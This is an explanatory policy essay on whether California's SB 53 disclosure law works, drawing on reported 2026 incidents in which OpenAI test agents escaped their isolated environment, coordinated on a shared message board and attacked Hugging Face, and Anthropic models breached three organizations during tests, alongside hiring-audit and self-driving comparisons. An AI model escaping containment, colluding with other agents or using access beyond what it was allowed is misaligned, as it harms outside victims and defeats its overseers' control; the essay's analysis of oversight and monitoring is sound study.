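In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to July 11–13.

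Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion itself. According to Fortune (2026), it published an account on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing days later and announced this on July 21.

SB 53 played no part in this. At a hearing in August, an official from the emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law defines four kinds of critical incident. Two require a death or injury, and a third requires harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents breaking into another company arguably came close to that. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho,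 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, thinks the governor should have signed the earlier bill.

The other incidents with a public record also came out in other ways:

| Incident | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | The victim, then OpenAI | 3 and 8 days after the attack ended |
| Anthropic's models break into three organizations | Anthropic | Up to about four months |
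| OpenAI agents act unexpectedly on US government websites | OpenAI, after a review | Unclear |
| OpenAI loses control of agents over 80 times | The attorney general, in a lawsuit | Unclear |

The earliest of Anthropic's three break-ins dated from April, but the company disclosed them at the end of July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI's announcement may have led Anthropic to search its own records, in which case one company's disclosure exposed another's problem. The government websites belonged to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

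The count of 80 came from the state's investigation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of these incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts and redacted messages. These are one side's claims, and OpenAI says it has cooperated. But if officials with subpoena power struggled to get the facts, a law that relies on companies to volunteer them will probably miss many of them.

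### Did publicity change what OpenAI did?

By August 18, OpenAI had responded to the attack by strengthening containment, expanding monitoring and slowing some training, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. It also told affected organizations what had happened.

Mandated disclosure did not cause these changes, because no disclosure law produced the news. Publicity may explain them only in part. A company whose agents have broken into someone else's servers has good reasons to fix the problem even if the public never hears about it, including the risk that the agents will do it again. A private call from Hugging Face might have been enough to get the company to start fixing it.

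OpenAI's pause on some work with its next model, Astra, is also weak evidence that disclosure changes behavior, because the company's own safety rules and test results explain the pause without press coverage. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the work until it had stronger security controls, after saying that the model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

Publicity had a clearer effect on governments. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened an investigation, issued a subpoena and sued. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading people about its safeguards. Unfair competition claims in California can rest on violations of other laws, so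 the state may yet use SB 53 in the case. California is asking the court to order changes and take away OpenAI's profits from the risky practices, which would cost the company far more than SB 53's fines.

The lawsuit also alleges that, for weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. SB 53's deadline for reporting an incident starts when the company discovers it. A company that doesn't watch its agents closely will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report, so the law gives it no reason to monitor them more closely.

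### Hiring tools and self-driving cars

Two older laws show how AI disclosure can fail even when the technology is better understood than frontier AI. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an annual independent bias audit and publish a summary. The audit reports an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75, but the law doesn't set a standard for what ratio is acceptable.

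On paper, the law meets the first two conditions fairly well because it requires a standard figure and an outside auditor. But *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found published audits from only 18 of the 391 employers it checked. The law applies only if a tool largely replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. So an employer with no audit might be breaking the law or might not be covered, and a job applicant can't tell which.

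The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In a December 2025 audit, New York State's comptroller reported that the responsible agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The agency had received two complaints in two years. Unraveling didn't help either, because applicants who need a job are in no position to punish companies that don't disclose.

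California's rules on self-driving cars produced plenty of data but a poor measure. Companies testing with a human driver had to report every disengagement, meaning each time the driver took over because the system failed or safety required it. Newspapers used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. For 2019, Baidu came first with 18,050 miles, ahead of Waymo with 13,219.

Baidu had driven only 108,300 miles in the state, with six disengagements. With so few events, its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about one every 8,000 miles to one every 49,000, so the data couldn't show which company was better. The companies also drove on different roads and used their own judgment about which takeovers counted. A company could even improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, the opposite of what the state wanted.

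For 2022, Cruise reported about 96,000 miles per disengagement, one of the best results. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. The state said Cruise had at first failed to show officials the part of the video that showed the dragging. It suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. The suspension changed Cruise's conduct at once, while years of published figures had given little warning of the problem.

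AI developers could game a published count of lost-control incidents in the same way, by defining "lost control" narrowly or stopping tests early. They don't need permits, so regulators have none to suspend.

### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters argue that a mandate protects careful companies from careless competitors. Anthropic backed SB 53 on these grounds, saying that without it companies would face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. This is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory, but it only explains why a law might prevent companies' safety practices from getting worse, not why it would improve them.

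Disclosure laws may also need time to become effective. Mary Graham's *Disclosure Dilemmas* points out that the first American rules on company accounts had no standard format, left out railroads and banks, and took decades to improve. AI disclosure could improve in the same way, and the Hugging Face attack may speed it up. Newsom has since signed two more bills on AI safeguards.

Some people think there isn't time to spend decades improving AI disclosure law. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory independent safety tests and mandatory disclosure of security incidents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. Investors who lost money in a fraud could recover and press for better financial accounts, but if an AI disclosure law is inadequate for its first twenty years,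 a catastrophe in that time might be much harder to learn from.

Industry groups objected that SB 53 was too strict. The Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby, said it imposed "sweeping restrictions" that would discourage new companies. That seems inconsistent with the text, which mostly requires developers with less than $500 million in revenue to publish a few basic facts and report critical incidents.

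In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger security against models bypassing internal controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Both requirements would govern what a company does rather than what it publishes. OpenAI stood to benefit, since it was already adding such measures and a law would make its competitors pay for them too. But if its agents roamed outside their test environment for weeks without anyone noticing, required monitoring would have done more to prevent the attack than any report, and would also have given the company information to disclose.
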